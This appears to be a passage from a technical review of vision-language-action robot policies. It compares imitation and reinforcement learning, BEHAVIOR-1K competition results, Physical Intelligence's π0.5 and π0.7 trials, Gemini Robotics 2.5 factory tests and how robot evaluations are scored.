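| Condition | Kind of change | Behaviour cloning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | None | 78% | 94% |
| New table | Visual | 72% | 84% |
| Strong image noise | Visual | 51% | 67% |
| New object | Semantic | 45% | 71% |
| New wording | Semantic | 67% | 89% |
| Choice between two new objects | Semantic | 30% | 58% |
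| New object and plate positions | Execution | 57% | 81% |
| New starting pose of the arm | Execution | 34% | 80% |
| Object moved during the attempt | Execution | 29% | 75% |

PPO was already 16 points ahead of behaviour cloning under training conditions, although the two policies are described in the paper as comparable there. It is therefore fairer to compare how much of that success each policy kept when conditions changed. Both kept about 90% on a new table, but when the arm started in a new pose, PPO kept 85% and behaviour cloning 43%.

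The theory of compounding errors predicts this pattern. During practice, the arm reached many more positions than it did on the motion planner's paths, and the PPO policy learned to try again after a failed grasp. The policy gained little robustness to new tables, textures or image noise, probably because it practised at the same 16 tables that appeared in the demonstrations.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. A motion planner makes few mistakes, so its demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. DAgger or human corrections might have closed much of the gap without rewards. The study also covers only one simulated task.

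This is also relevant to the random-placement results. Every training scene contained only one object to pick up, but when two familiar objects were on the table, the cloned policy put the right one on the plate in 62% of attempts. A policy that chose an object at random and placed it successfully 78% of the time would get the right one there about 39% of the time. OpenVLA had therefore kept some ability to match names to objects, even though the training scenes never required it to choose. The arm, model and placement area differed from those in Emukpere's study, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

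### RECAP, step by step

A real robot cannot practise millions of times, and errors there cost broken cups. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe RECAP, a method Physical Intelligence developed to get more out of a few hundred attempts. It starts with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned on demonstrations of the target task. Engineers then repeat four steps:

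1. They run the robot on the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts takes over to correct a mistake.
2. They train a second network, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. It learns to give very low values to situations that led to failure.
3. A program uses these predictions to compute the advantage of each movement, and labels it "positive" or "negative".
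4. They fine-tune the VLA on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra text input. When the robot next runs, the software always supplies the label "positive".

The value function handles the difficulty that a failure may appear long after its cause. If a robot grips the coffee holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle, it fails only when it tries to lock the holder in. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. For a movement at time t, the advantage is

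A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(t + 50) − V(t)

V is the predicted total of all future rewards. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps, so V is −1,000. If it predicts 900 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If a bad grip instead raises the prediction to 1,200, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250, and the program can mark the grip as bad before anything visibly fails.

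RECAP usually sets the threshold for "positive" so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualifies. Human corrections always count as positive. Because its last step is ordinary supervised training, RECAP works with flow matching. PPO needs action probabilities, which flow matching doesn't readily give. On folding T-shirts and shorts, a version of PPO trained on the same data had far lower throughput than RECAP.

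### What practice achieved on real robots

The team used RECAP to train a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. They measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, because a robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt is too slow to be useful, even if it always succeeds.

Adding the robot's own experience and the corrections more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and varied laundry. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's web article on the work, states that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. That would mean espresso failures fell at least fivefold, rather than by about half, so the size of the improvement on this task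 is uncertain.

The amount of practice was modest. For espresso, the team collected 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, it collected two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections, and throughput rose by 50%. Success was already high, so most of the gain came from speed. Box assembly needed more data, and its throughput fell after the first round before reaching twice the starting level after the second.

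RECAP could also correct a specific failure. The robot often failed to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up when the shirt started in an awkward position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Other methods need even less practice. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task evaluated, after an average of 19 minutes of robot data per task. The tasks included plugging in a string of lights and knocking a pool ball into a pocket. Together with RECAP, this is strong evidence that training only on demonstrations was limiting reliability, at least on tasks the robot could already do some of the time.

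### Tasks the robot has not practised

RECAP uses the same reward formula for every task, but somebody still has to decide what counts as success in each one. A shirt had to be folded and stacked within 500 seconds, and an espresso had to be served within 200 seconds without spilling. People also labelled the attempts and reset the scene. Nobody could write such a rule in advance for "clean up after breakfast", because members of a family may disagree about whether leftover toast should be thrown away.

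The improvements were also shown only on the practised task. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate specialist model for each task and did not report whether practice at making espresso helped with anything else. The laundry specialist folded unfamiliar garments in a new home, so it generalised to new objects and surroundings within one task. The robot also explores mostly by trying small variations on what it already does, so one that has never wiped a table is unlikely to discover wiping. Physical Intelligence therefore expects robots to keep learning new behaviours from demonstrations and perfecting them through experience.

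Some work from 2026 uses reinforcement learning to try to improve performance beyond the tasks used in training. The reasoning model that outscored π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, but the two systems differ too much to attribute its higher score to that training.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) proposes to make practising new tasks easier by using a world model to predict what the cameras would show after each movement and an existing VLM to judge whether the imagined attempt succeeded. Neither model needs training on the new task, so engineers would not have to write a reward or put a robot at risk. The policy still practises the new task in imagined scenes, so the method makes new tasks easier to learn but does not show that practice at one task carries over to another. It also depends on the VLM's judgement, because the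 policy will learn to leave plates dirty if the VLM accepts dirty plates as clean.

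## Long household tasks in simulation

Most of the tests described so far last from a few seconds to a minute or two. BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark from Stanford University, has tasks that take a person several minutes, such as loading a car or cooking bacon. The best score in competitions based on it rose from 0.26 in 2025 to 0.68 in 2026, but every task in both competitions also appeared in the training data.

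### Goals written as conditions

BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, chosen using a survey of what people wanted robots to do for them. It also has 50 interactive scenes, around 10,000 objects and a simulator called OmniGibson (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025). OmniGibson models rigid objects, cloth and liquids. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation*, it also models heating, cooling and cutting, so a robot can cook food or wipe up a spill.

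Each activity's goal is a set of conditions that the simulator can check. For clearing a breakfast table there might be five: both plates and the mug are in the dishwasher, the milk is in the fridge, and the fridge door is closed. The ranking uses a partial-credit score, the Q-score, averaged over attempts and tasks. A robot that meets three of the five conditions scores 0.6 for that attempt. If a goal allows alternatives, such as putting a book on either of two shelves, the score uses the one the robot came closest to meeting, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025).

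### The 2025 challenge

For the first competition, the organisers selected 50 activities and provided 200 demonstrations of each, or 10,000 in total, lasting more than 1,200 hours. People recorded them by controlling a simulated robot that had a mobile base and two arms. The tasks took them 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest task took an average of 14 minutes. A policy had twice the average human time to finish.

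Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) rules, instances of the same task differ only in where the robot and the relevant objects start. Teams tested their policies on ten public instances of each task, and the organisers ran the five leading entries on ten hidden ones.

Eighteen teams entered. The winner, Robot Learning Collective, was a group of three independent researchers with a budget of about $13,000. Its policy scored 0.26 on the hidden instances and fully completed the task in 12.4% of attempts. Comet, a team from NVIDIA, scored 0.25 and completed 11.4%. The third-placed team scored 0.16, and ten teams scored less than 0.02 on the public instances. Completed attempts contributed 0.124 to the winner's score, so about half of it came from attempts the robot did not finish.

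### Fifty codes instead of language

Both leading teams fine-tuned π0.5. The winning team replaced the model's text input with task codes (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*). Each of the 50 codes is a list of 2,048 numbers that the model learned during training. To make the robot cook hot dogs, the software supplies the code for that task.

Identifying tasks by code was sensible for a competition with a fixed list of tasks, but it means that nobody can give the robot a new one. "Clean up after breakfast" has no code, and the policy could not use an additional code until the team had trained it on demonstrations of that task. Users also cannot tell the robot to leave the newspaper where it is. Larchenko and colleagues point out that the challenge does not test new kinds of object, understanding of language or new tasks. Its scores measure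 how well a policy carries out a long, familiar task from a new starting arrangement, not how well it handles open-ended requests.

### Stage tracking, noise and a gripper rule

The team made other changes to handle long tasks. In one task, the robot picks up a radio, turns it on and puts it back. While the robot holds the radio, its camera image looks almost the same before and after it turns the radio on, so the image alone does not show what to do next. The team therefore divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the model to predict the current one. The software keeps the last three predictions. It moves to the next stage when at least two of them are for that stage, and goes back a stage only when all three agree. The policy receives the resulting stage as an extra input.

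The team also changed the random noise from which flow matching starts. Ordinary noise uses an independent random number for each joint at each moment, whereas real movements are smooth and coordinated. The winning system draws its noise ε from

ε ~ N(0, 0.5Σ + 0.5I)

N is a normal distribution with mean 0. Σ is a table of the correlations between all the numbers in a chunk of movement, measured in the demonstrations, and I is the same table for independent numbers. A chunk has 30 time steps of 23 numbers each, so Σ has 690 rows and columns. If a joint's values at two successive steps have a correlation of 0.98, the corresponding noise values have a correlation of 0.49. The noise therefore slightly resembles a movement, which makes the first refinement steps easier to learn.

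The third change was a hand-written rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations. Without the rule, a robot that missed an object often closed its gripper on air and got stuck, because the demonstrations almost never showed a gripper reopening after a failed grasp. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. This suggests that many failures on those tasks happened because the robot did not try again, even though it was able to grasp the object.

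Larchenko and colleagues put winning ahead of controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much the stages and the noise contributed.

### Why the 2025 robots failed

The winners labelled the causes of failure in 15 of the 50 tasks, a process they describe as subjective. About a third of the failures came from clumsily picking up or releasing objects. The next largest groups were errors of order, such as stopping too early, and confused behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The robot also sometimes fell backwards while squatting to reach the floor, or repeatedly searched the same area.

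Longer tasks were harder to complete, but length did not seem to be a fundamental obstacle, because the robot could still meet many of their conditions. The tasks it never completed usually contained either one very precise step, at which human operators often failed too, or a sequence that it had to follow carefully. If one subtask in a chain nearly always fails, the success rate for the whole task will be close to zero.

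The recording method made recovery from mistakes harder to learn. When an operator failed at a step, the simulator returned to the start of that step, so the demonstrations contained almost no mistakes or corrections. Policies trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes, but the policy trained on all 50 tasks sometimes picked up objects it had dropped, apparently by using skills from other tasks.

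The runners-up, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025), also found that variety helped. In *Openpi Comet*, they report that training on one task at a time led to success on only two tasks. The number grew as they trained on 7, 10 and then all 50 tasks together. They also had the policy attempt tasks from slightly altered starting poses, and added its successful attempts to the training data. Three rounds of about 8,500 attempts each raised the public score from 0.19 to 0.22. They considered this inefficient and suggested that an expert policy could correct the robot's mistakes, as in DAgger.

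The two teams came to opposite conclusions about how to represent movements. The winners trained their policy to predict changes in joint position. When Qu and colleagues tried this on the radio task, the robot never succeeded, whereas it succeeded in 30% of attempts when the policy predicted absolute positions. Sharper camera images then raised success to 60%. These tests covered only one task, so the results may not hold for the other 49.

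### The 2026 challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) had 100 tasks and 20,000 demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours. The organisers supplied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 as baselines for teams to build on. They increased the number of houses from three to seven and reduced the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading results on 20 hidden instances per task.

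| Place | Team | Partial-credit score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

A Huawei team called The North Star came fourth in 2025, with a score of 0.12. The leaderboard lists the 2026 winner's method as a hierarchical form of recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves itself, but this label is too brief to explain the lead. The second and third teams used world action models, which predict future camera images together with movements, as GR00T 2 does. The only top-six entry listed as a VLA came sixth, and it also used recursive self-improvement.

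The second-placed system, by He and colleagues, is built on Cosmos 3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with 16 billion parameters. It receives written instructions and images from the past two seconds. It also receives a task code and a predicted stage like those of the 2025 winner, so it too is tied to a fixed list of tasks.

The team also trained 17 LoRA adapters, each for a group of five or six tasks. No two tasks in a group start in the same room of the same house, so the model can identify the task from the starting room even if it ignores the instruction. Grouping tasks this way does not teach the model to follow instructions.

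The score on the public instances rose from 0.434 to 0.494 when the team added these adapters. It reached 0.613 after further changes, including settings chosen for each task and separate adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing. Choosing settings by their public scores could have inflated the result, but a slightly more complex version scored 0.615 on the hidden instances.

The choice of model may have mattered less than this specialisation. The 2025 winners entered again with a single version of π0.5 for all 100 tasks, which scored 0.392 on the public instances, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). That is only 0.04 below Cosmos 3 without adapters, although the two systems differ in other ways. He and colleagues report a substantial improvement when they switched from π0.5 in early experiments, but give no figures. The 2025 winners finished ninth, scoring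 0.446 after they gave some of the hardest tasks to GPT-6 Astra, a general model.

Scores have risen since 2025 on the original 50 tasks, so easier tasks do not explain the improvement. On the public instances of these tasks, the 2025 winner scored 0.26 and completed 11.2% of attempts, while the system of He and colleagues scored 0.59 and completed 38.1%, with less time allowed. Its failed attempts met about 33% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 17% for the 2025 winner. The teams' ranking depends partly on the choice of tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 0.62 on these 50 tasks for the system that finished fourth overall.

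### Failures that repeat

He and colleagues ran their final system 30 times on each task, three times on each of ten instances.

| Task | Partial-credit score | Completed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing honey | 1.00 | 30 |
| Turning on a radio | 0.67 | 20 |
| Cleaning up plates and food | 0.58 | 12 |
| Sorting vegetables | 0.71 | 1 |
| Picking up toys | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cleaning a trumpet | 0.00 | 0 |

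The robot usually sorted most of the vegetables but almost never all of them. Its partial-credit score was therefore higher than on the radio task, even though it completed the radio task 20 times. Mostly sorted vegetables may still be useful to a family.

When He and colleagues took the best result for each instance from all their past evaluations, the success rate rose from 41% to 79.5%. They conclude that the system can do most of the tasks but not consistently. Failures also tend to repeat on the same instances. Their paper reports ten runs over all 100 tasks, with success rates between 21% and 42%. If all instances had been equally likely to succeed in each run, independently of the other runs, fewer than 2% would have remained unsolved after ten runs, but 20.5% did.

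The tray's unfamiliar position may explain some of the repeated failures in the bacon task. In all 199 training demonstrations that the 2025 winners examined for this task, the tray was at about the same height in the fridge. In seven of the ten public instances, it was on a shelf about 41 cm lower. In three runs of ten attempts each, the system of He and colleagues completed the task once, three times and once. A policy that can only use the higher shelf would be expected to produce such results, but other failures could produce them too.

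### Short and composite tasks in RoboCasa

The BEHAVIOR challenges test policies in the same houses where people recorded the demonstrations. *RoboCasa365* (2026), the latest version of a kitchen simulator, varies the surroundings much more. It has 365 tasks, 2,500 kitchens for pretraining and 10 separate target kitchens. Its short "atomic" tasks need a single skill, such as closing a fridge, while its composite tasks need several skills in sequence.

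A high RoboCasa score may therefore involve no long tasks. *μ₀* (2026), for example, reports tests on eight atomic tasks, including opening a fridge and turning on a microwave. The kitchen layout and objects changed between attempts, so the tests measured visual generalisation and, to some extent, behavioural generalisation, but not whether the robot could do one task after another.

A robot that succeeds at separate skills may still fail at a task that combines them. For example, it may open a fridge reliably when the simulator places it at the right distance, but fail when it has driven there itself and stopped too close. Rui and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that completing one skill on BEHAVIOR does not always leave the robot in a suitable position for the next. *Behavior-Skill* (2026) makes it possible to study this problem by testing the same skills both within whole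 tasks and on their own, starting from valid intermediate states.

### What a simulated house leaves out

In simulation, researchers can repeat a long task many times from known starting positions and score every attempt by the same rule, but this is still slow. The 2025 winners estimated that 500 attempts would take about ten days on one machine, and rented 20 graphics cards to finish in under two days.

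The simulator also pauses while the robot's system computes its next action. Each step advances the simulation by a thirtieth of a second, but the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allowed an average of one second of real time per step. For the longest task, this allowed nearly 11 hours to complete about 22 minutes of simulated time. On 60 tasks, successful attempts by the system of He and colleagues took an average of 211 simulated seconds, compared with 313 for the human demonstrations. But the system processed only a little over four steps a second when it ran one task at a time, so a real robot controlled at 30 steps a second would have had to slow down or pause while events around it, such as milk pouring, continued.

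Most side effects also don't change the scores, because the scores depend only on which goal conditions are met at the end. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to the dishwasher loses no points unless the vase is part of the goal or the pieces get in its way.

The simulator may be harder than a real home in some respects. Its operators found the humanoid-like robot difficult to control, and some steps needed more precision than they could reliably manage. Robot Learning Collective thinks the main failures resemble those of real robots trained by imitation. But neither competition had a real-robot round, and Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 in real homes used different tasks, so a score of 0.68 cannot be converted into a success rate in a real home.

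## Trials on real robots in unfamiliar homes and factories

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind have tested VLAs in homes absent from the training data, on robots with no demonstrations of the task, and in working car plants. These trials are the strongest evidence that fine-tuned systems can generalise. However, nearly all come from the companies that built the systems, and each covers only some of what would be new to a robot in a family's home.

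### π0.5 in three new homes

π0.5 controls a wheeled robot with two arms and an adjustable torso. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how it carries out a general command such as "place the dishes in the sink" in two steps:

π(a, s | o, l) = π(s | o, l) × π(a | o, s)

Here l is the command and o is the camera images and joint positions. The model uses these to generate a subtask s, such as "pick up the cup". It then generates a chunk of movements a from the subtask and the observations, without using the original command. Unlike Hi Robot, π0.5 uses one network for both steps. The network also controls the wheels, with no separate software to plan a route or check for collisions.

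Black and colleagues tested their robots in three real homes on three tasks: putting dishes in the sink, putting an item away in a drawer, and putting clothes in a laundry basket. Each task took about two to five minutes, and the robots attempted it ten times in each home. The team reports that they succeeded consistently in all three homes. The robots can also spend 10 to 15 minutes cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom, but the scored tasks were shorter.

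The results are partial-credit scores. For the dishes, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four items and another for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picks up all four but gets none into the sink scores 50%. Black and colleagues also left out attempts they cancelled because of robot faults, time limits or other causes. If some of those would have ended in failure, the scores are a little too high.

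All the scored tasks were in the training data, so the trials tested whether π0.5 could do familiar chores in new rooms, with new furniture and objects. This is mostly a test of visual and behavioural generalisation, but it is still much more demanding than most earlier tests of VLAs. Failures often involved something particular to the home, such as an unfamiliar drawer handle or a cabinet that was hard to open. Sometimes the robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe, or the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times.

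### How many homes the training data need

Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct examples for each version, so the comparison measures the effect of the variety of homes, not the amount of data. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms on the three tasks above and on making a bed.

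The average score generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the model scored about as well as a control model whose training data included the test rooms. For these chores, data from about a hundred homes seems to have been enough to make up for having none from the test rooms. However, the standard test was 40 attempts per model, so it could have missed a modest difference.

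Two further models were trained only on data from the mobile robots, one using data from the 104 locations and the other using data from the test rooms. Both did significantly worse than the full model, so a broad mixture of other data evidently helped more than demonstrations from the test rooms themselves.

The team also tested whether the robot followed instructions. They placed five objects on a kitchen counter and named one, which was always farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the words would pick correctly about 20% of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training locations, and it rose faster for familiar kinds of object, such as bowls and scissors, than for kinds absent from the training data, such as a funnel or safety goggles.

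### What happens without each kind of data

π0.5's training included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources. Black and colleagues removed these sources in turn and tested the resulting models in the mock homes.

| Data left out | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stationary robot arms in many homes | Significantly worse at chores and at following instructions |
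| Various robots in laboratories | Significantly worse at both |
| Both of the above | Chores suffered even more |
| Captions, questions and object locations from the web | No significant change on chores, but significantly worse with unfamiliar kinds of object |
| Subtask labels | Significantly worse at chores |
| Recordings of people directing the robot step by step in words | Significantly worse at chores |

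The model learned movements mainly from other robots' data, while the web data helped it recognise what people were asking for. Lin and colleagues' co-training study found a similar pattern. Puzzlingly, leaving the web data out of the whole model made no significant difference to the chores, but leaving it out of only the part that chooses subtasks made the robot significantly worse.

Black and colleagues also compared different ways of choosing the subtasks. π0.5 did better choosing its own subtasks than following a human expert's choices, perhaps because it had learned which subtasks it could carry out. The second-best version was trained on subtask labels but did not generate any subtasks when it ran, so much of the benefit came from learning to predict them. Having GPT-4 choose the subtasks worked worst, but GPT-4 is now a very old model.

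### Telling π0.7 how to do a task

Developers usually discard failed or clumsy recordings, because a model trained by behaviour cloning would imitate them. π0.7, a model with 5 billion parameters that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, learns from them too. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. When the robot runs, the software always prompts the model for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings of that task reached. These labels resemble the "positive" label in RECAP but are more detailed.

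To test the labels, the team trained models with and without them to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, but the extra recordings could make models trained without labels perform worse.

π0.7 can also receive a subgoal image, a picture of what its cameras should show a few seconds later. A separate image-generation model with 14 billion parameters draws it from the current view and the subtask. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards, so the robot keeps moving while it waits. A picture can convey details that a short instruction leaves out, such as how to grip a fridge handle.

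Without further fine-tuning, π0.7 matched the specialist models that the company had trained with RECAP to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. Its hourly throughput was higher than theirs on boxes and varied laundry. Since its training data included the specialist models' attempts, this shows that one model can absorb the skills of several, but it doesn't show that the model can handle something new.

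In more demanding tests, people gave 14 sequences of three to six instructions to π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 did, and was also much better at unusual requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".

In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues also tested the opposite instruction, to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. A policy that infers its task from the scene would still sort everything the usual way. π0.7 did significantly better than earlier models on this test.

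In a second test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the team had only collected data for the reverse task. π0.7 needed subgoal images to do this. The model that generated them had learned from web images and videos, so it could presumably draw food in a fridge even though no recording showed a robot putting it there. This approach lets the policy use web knowledge without having to retain it.

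### Folding shirts on an industrial arm

In the most striking result, π0.7 folded towels and T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although Physical Intelligence had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It had recorded most of its laundry folding on a lighter two-armed robot. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. Subgoal images improved π0.7's performance.

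π0.7 also changed its technique. On the lighter robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits the heavier arm better. This looks like progress over RT-2, which had shown no new movements. But only the combination of arm and task was new. π0.7 had learned other tasks from UR5e recordings, and it may have combined a grasp from those with a folding sequence from the other robot.

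For comparison, ten people controlled the same arms remotely. They were among the most experienced 2% of the company's operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

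The operators' success rate cannot be quite right, because 24 successes in 30 attempts would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. More importantly, 24 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%, so the similar scores do not show that π0.7 was exactly as good as the operators. The team found this arm hard to steer, and the operators would probably have improved with practice. Even so, a success rate near 80% on a delicate task, with no demonstrations on that robot, is a large advance on earlier VLAs.

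### New tasks, sometimes with a coach

π0.7 could also do some short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data, including pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. It could not do long ones from a single request. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, because the task had several stages and could take up to five minutes.

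However, a person could coach the robot through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a high-level policy on records of these coaching sessions so that it could give the instructions itself. On five tasks, this policy did roughly as well as the human coach, and nobody had to record new movements. Coaching is much easier than steering two arms remotely, but a person still has to break each new task into steps. A family that says "clean up after breakfast" expects the robot to work out those steps itself.

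According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two groups, because their dataset is so large that a related skill may appear under another label or as part of a different task. For example, similar kitchen appliances appeared in human videos and in datasets from other groups. Whether a robot invents a skill or recombines old ones matters for predicting its performance, because a robot that recombines known skills may still fail when a task needs one it has never encountered. The paper points out that a family would not care about this difference.

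Ai and colleagues tested how the variety of tasks in training affects performance on new tasks, which the earlier scaling study had left open. They trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. The model without the most varied data did significantly worse on short new tasks. This suggests that task variety helps, although it doesn't show how quickly the benefit grows as variety increases.

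### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind also divides the work between two levels, but uses a separate model for each. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the system, released in July 2026. The VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles conversation with people, plans the steps and tracks progress. The VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, produces the movements and can control a whole humanoid robot. When asked to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it over and puts it in the bin.

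A smaller version runs on the robot's own computer. The company can adapt it to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. π0.7, by contrast, folded shirts without any folding data from the new robot. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster, and the announcement relies on demonstrations and gives no success rates.

The next version came with figures. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable VLA. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The three examples below come from a Chinese press report on the release, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

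| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The improvement is large but uneven. The robot closes almost every toolbox but still fails at sweeping about half the time. Over all 200 tasks, success rose by 30% to 100% depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 30% gain would raise a success rate from 50% to 65%. The mug task's relative gain was about 159%, well above the 30% to 100% range, so the published examples probably improved more than most tasks.

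*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), another Chinese report, points out that the results come from laboratory tests. These results show that the model is more skilful than its predecessor, but they are weaker evidence of generalisation, because a model can improve at a list of tasks just by learning those tasks better.

### Sorting brackets in car plants

DeepMind also tested the system with the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. The planning model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

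The 96% score is a real achievement, since loose brackets lie at all angles and the robot had to work outside the laboratory. But it is weak evidence of how well the robot would work in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the trial covered few of the differences it would meet in a family's home. The task, parts and containers were fixed in advance, success was easy to define, and nobody gave the robot a vague request or changed their mind halfway through.

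Whether 96% is good also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each bracket is an attempt, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only about 44% of the time, because mistakes add up as they do over a chain of subtasks. If each attempt is a whole container, the robot is far more reliable.

The number of attempts matters as well, and 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepMind has not disclosed it, nor how long each task took or how fast the line moved. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

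(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

If a robot succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 87% to 99%. At the low end, the robot fails about once in 7 attempts, and at the high end about once in 90, a difference that could decide whether a factory can use it. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval narrows to between 95% and 97%. Real-robot studies typically make about 10 attempts, and 8 successes in 10 give an interval from 49% to 94%.

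The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If the robot fails whenever two brackets are tangled, and one bin holds most of the tangled brackets, even 1,000 attempts from a few bins could give a misleading rate.

### Tests that developers do not control

A developer who chooses the tasks, the rooms and the scoring can make a policy look better than it is, even without meaning to. RoboArena, which began in 2025 with evaluators at seven academic institutions, takes these choices away from the developer. The evaluators all use the same type of robot arm but choose their own scenes and instructions. They run two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, then record which did better.

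The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

If policy A's strength exceeds policy B's by 1, A should win about 73% of their comparisons. Blind trials in many laboratories are much harder to tune for than a fixed benchmark such as LIBERO. However, a ranking doesn't show how often a robot succeeds. A policy that completes one task in five can rank first if its rivals complete one in ten. The tests also use a stationary arm, so they don't cover moving around a home.

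Robot competitions cover more of what a household robot has to do. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes the household event of the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which 38 teams entered in August 2026. The event took place in a smart apartment in Beijing and had a maximum score of 300 points.

| Task | Points |
|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | 75 |
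| Folding clothes in the bedroom | 100 |
| Washing laundry and hanging it up | 125 |

Robots lost points for collisions, dropped items and crossing boundaries. At some point a voice told the robot that a parcel had arrived, and it had to stop, bring the parcel inside, then resume its task. This tests whether a robot can remember an unfinished job, which few of the other trials do. The teams could presumably prepare for the parcel, so only its timing would have been a surprise.

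If a person intervened at any point, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its score. A robot that earned 240 points with one moment of help would therefore rank below one that earned 130 alone. The rule is severe, but it addresses a real problem, because viewers of robot demonstrations often cannot tell how much a person contributed. An operator who rescues a stuck robot even once may have supplied the recovery that the policy lacked.

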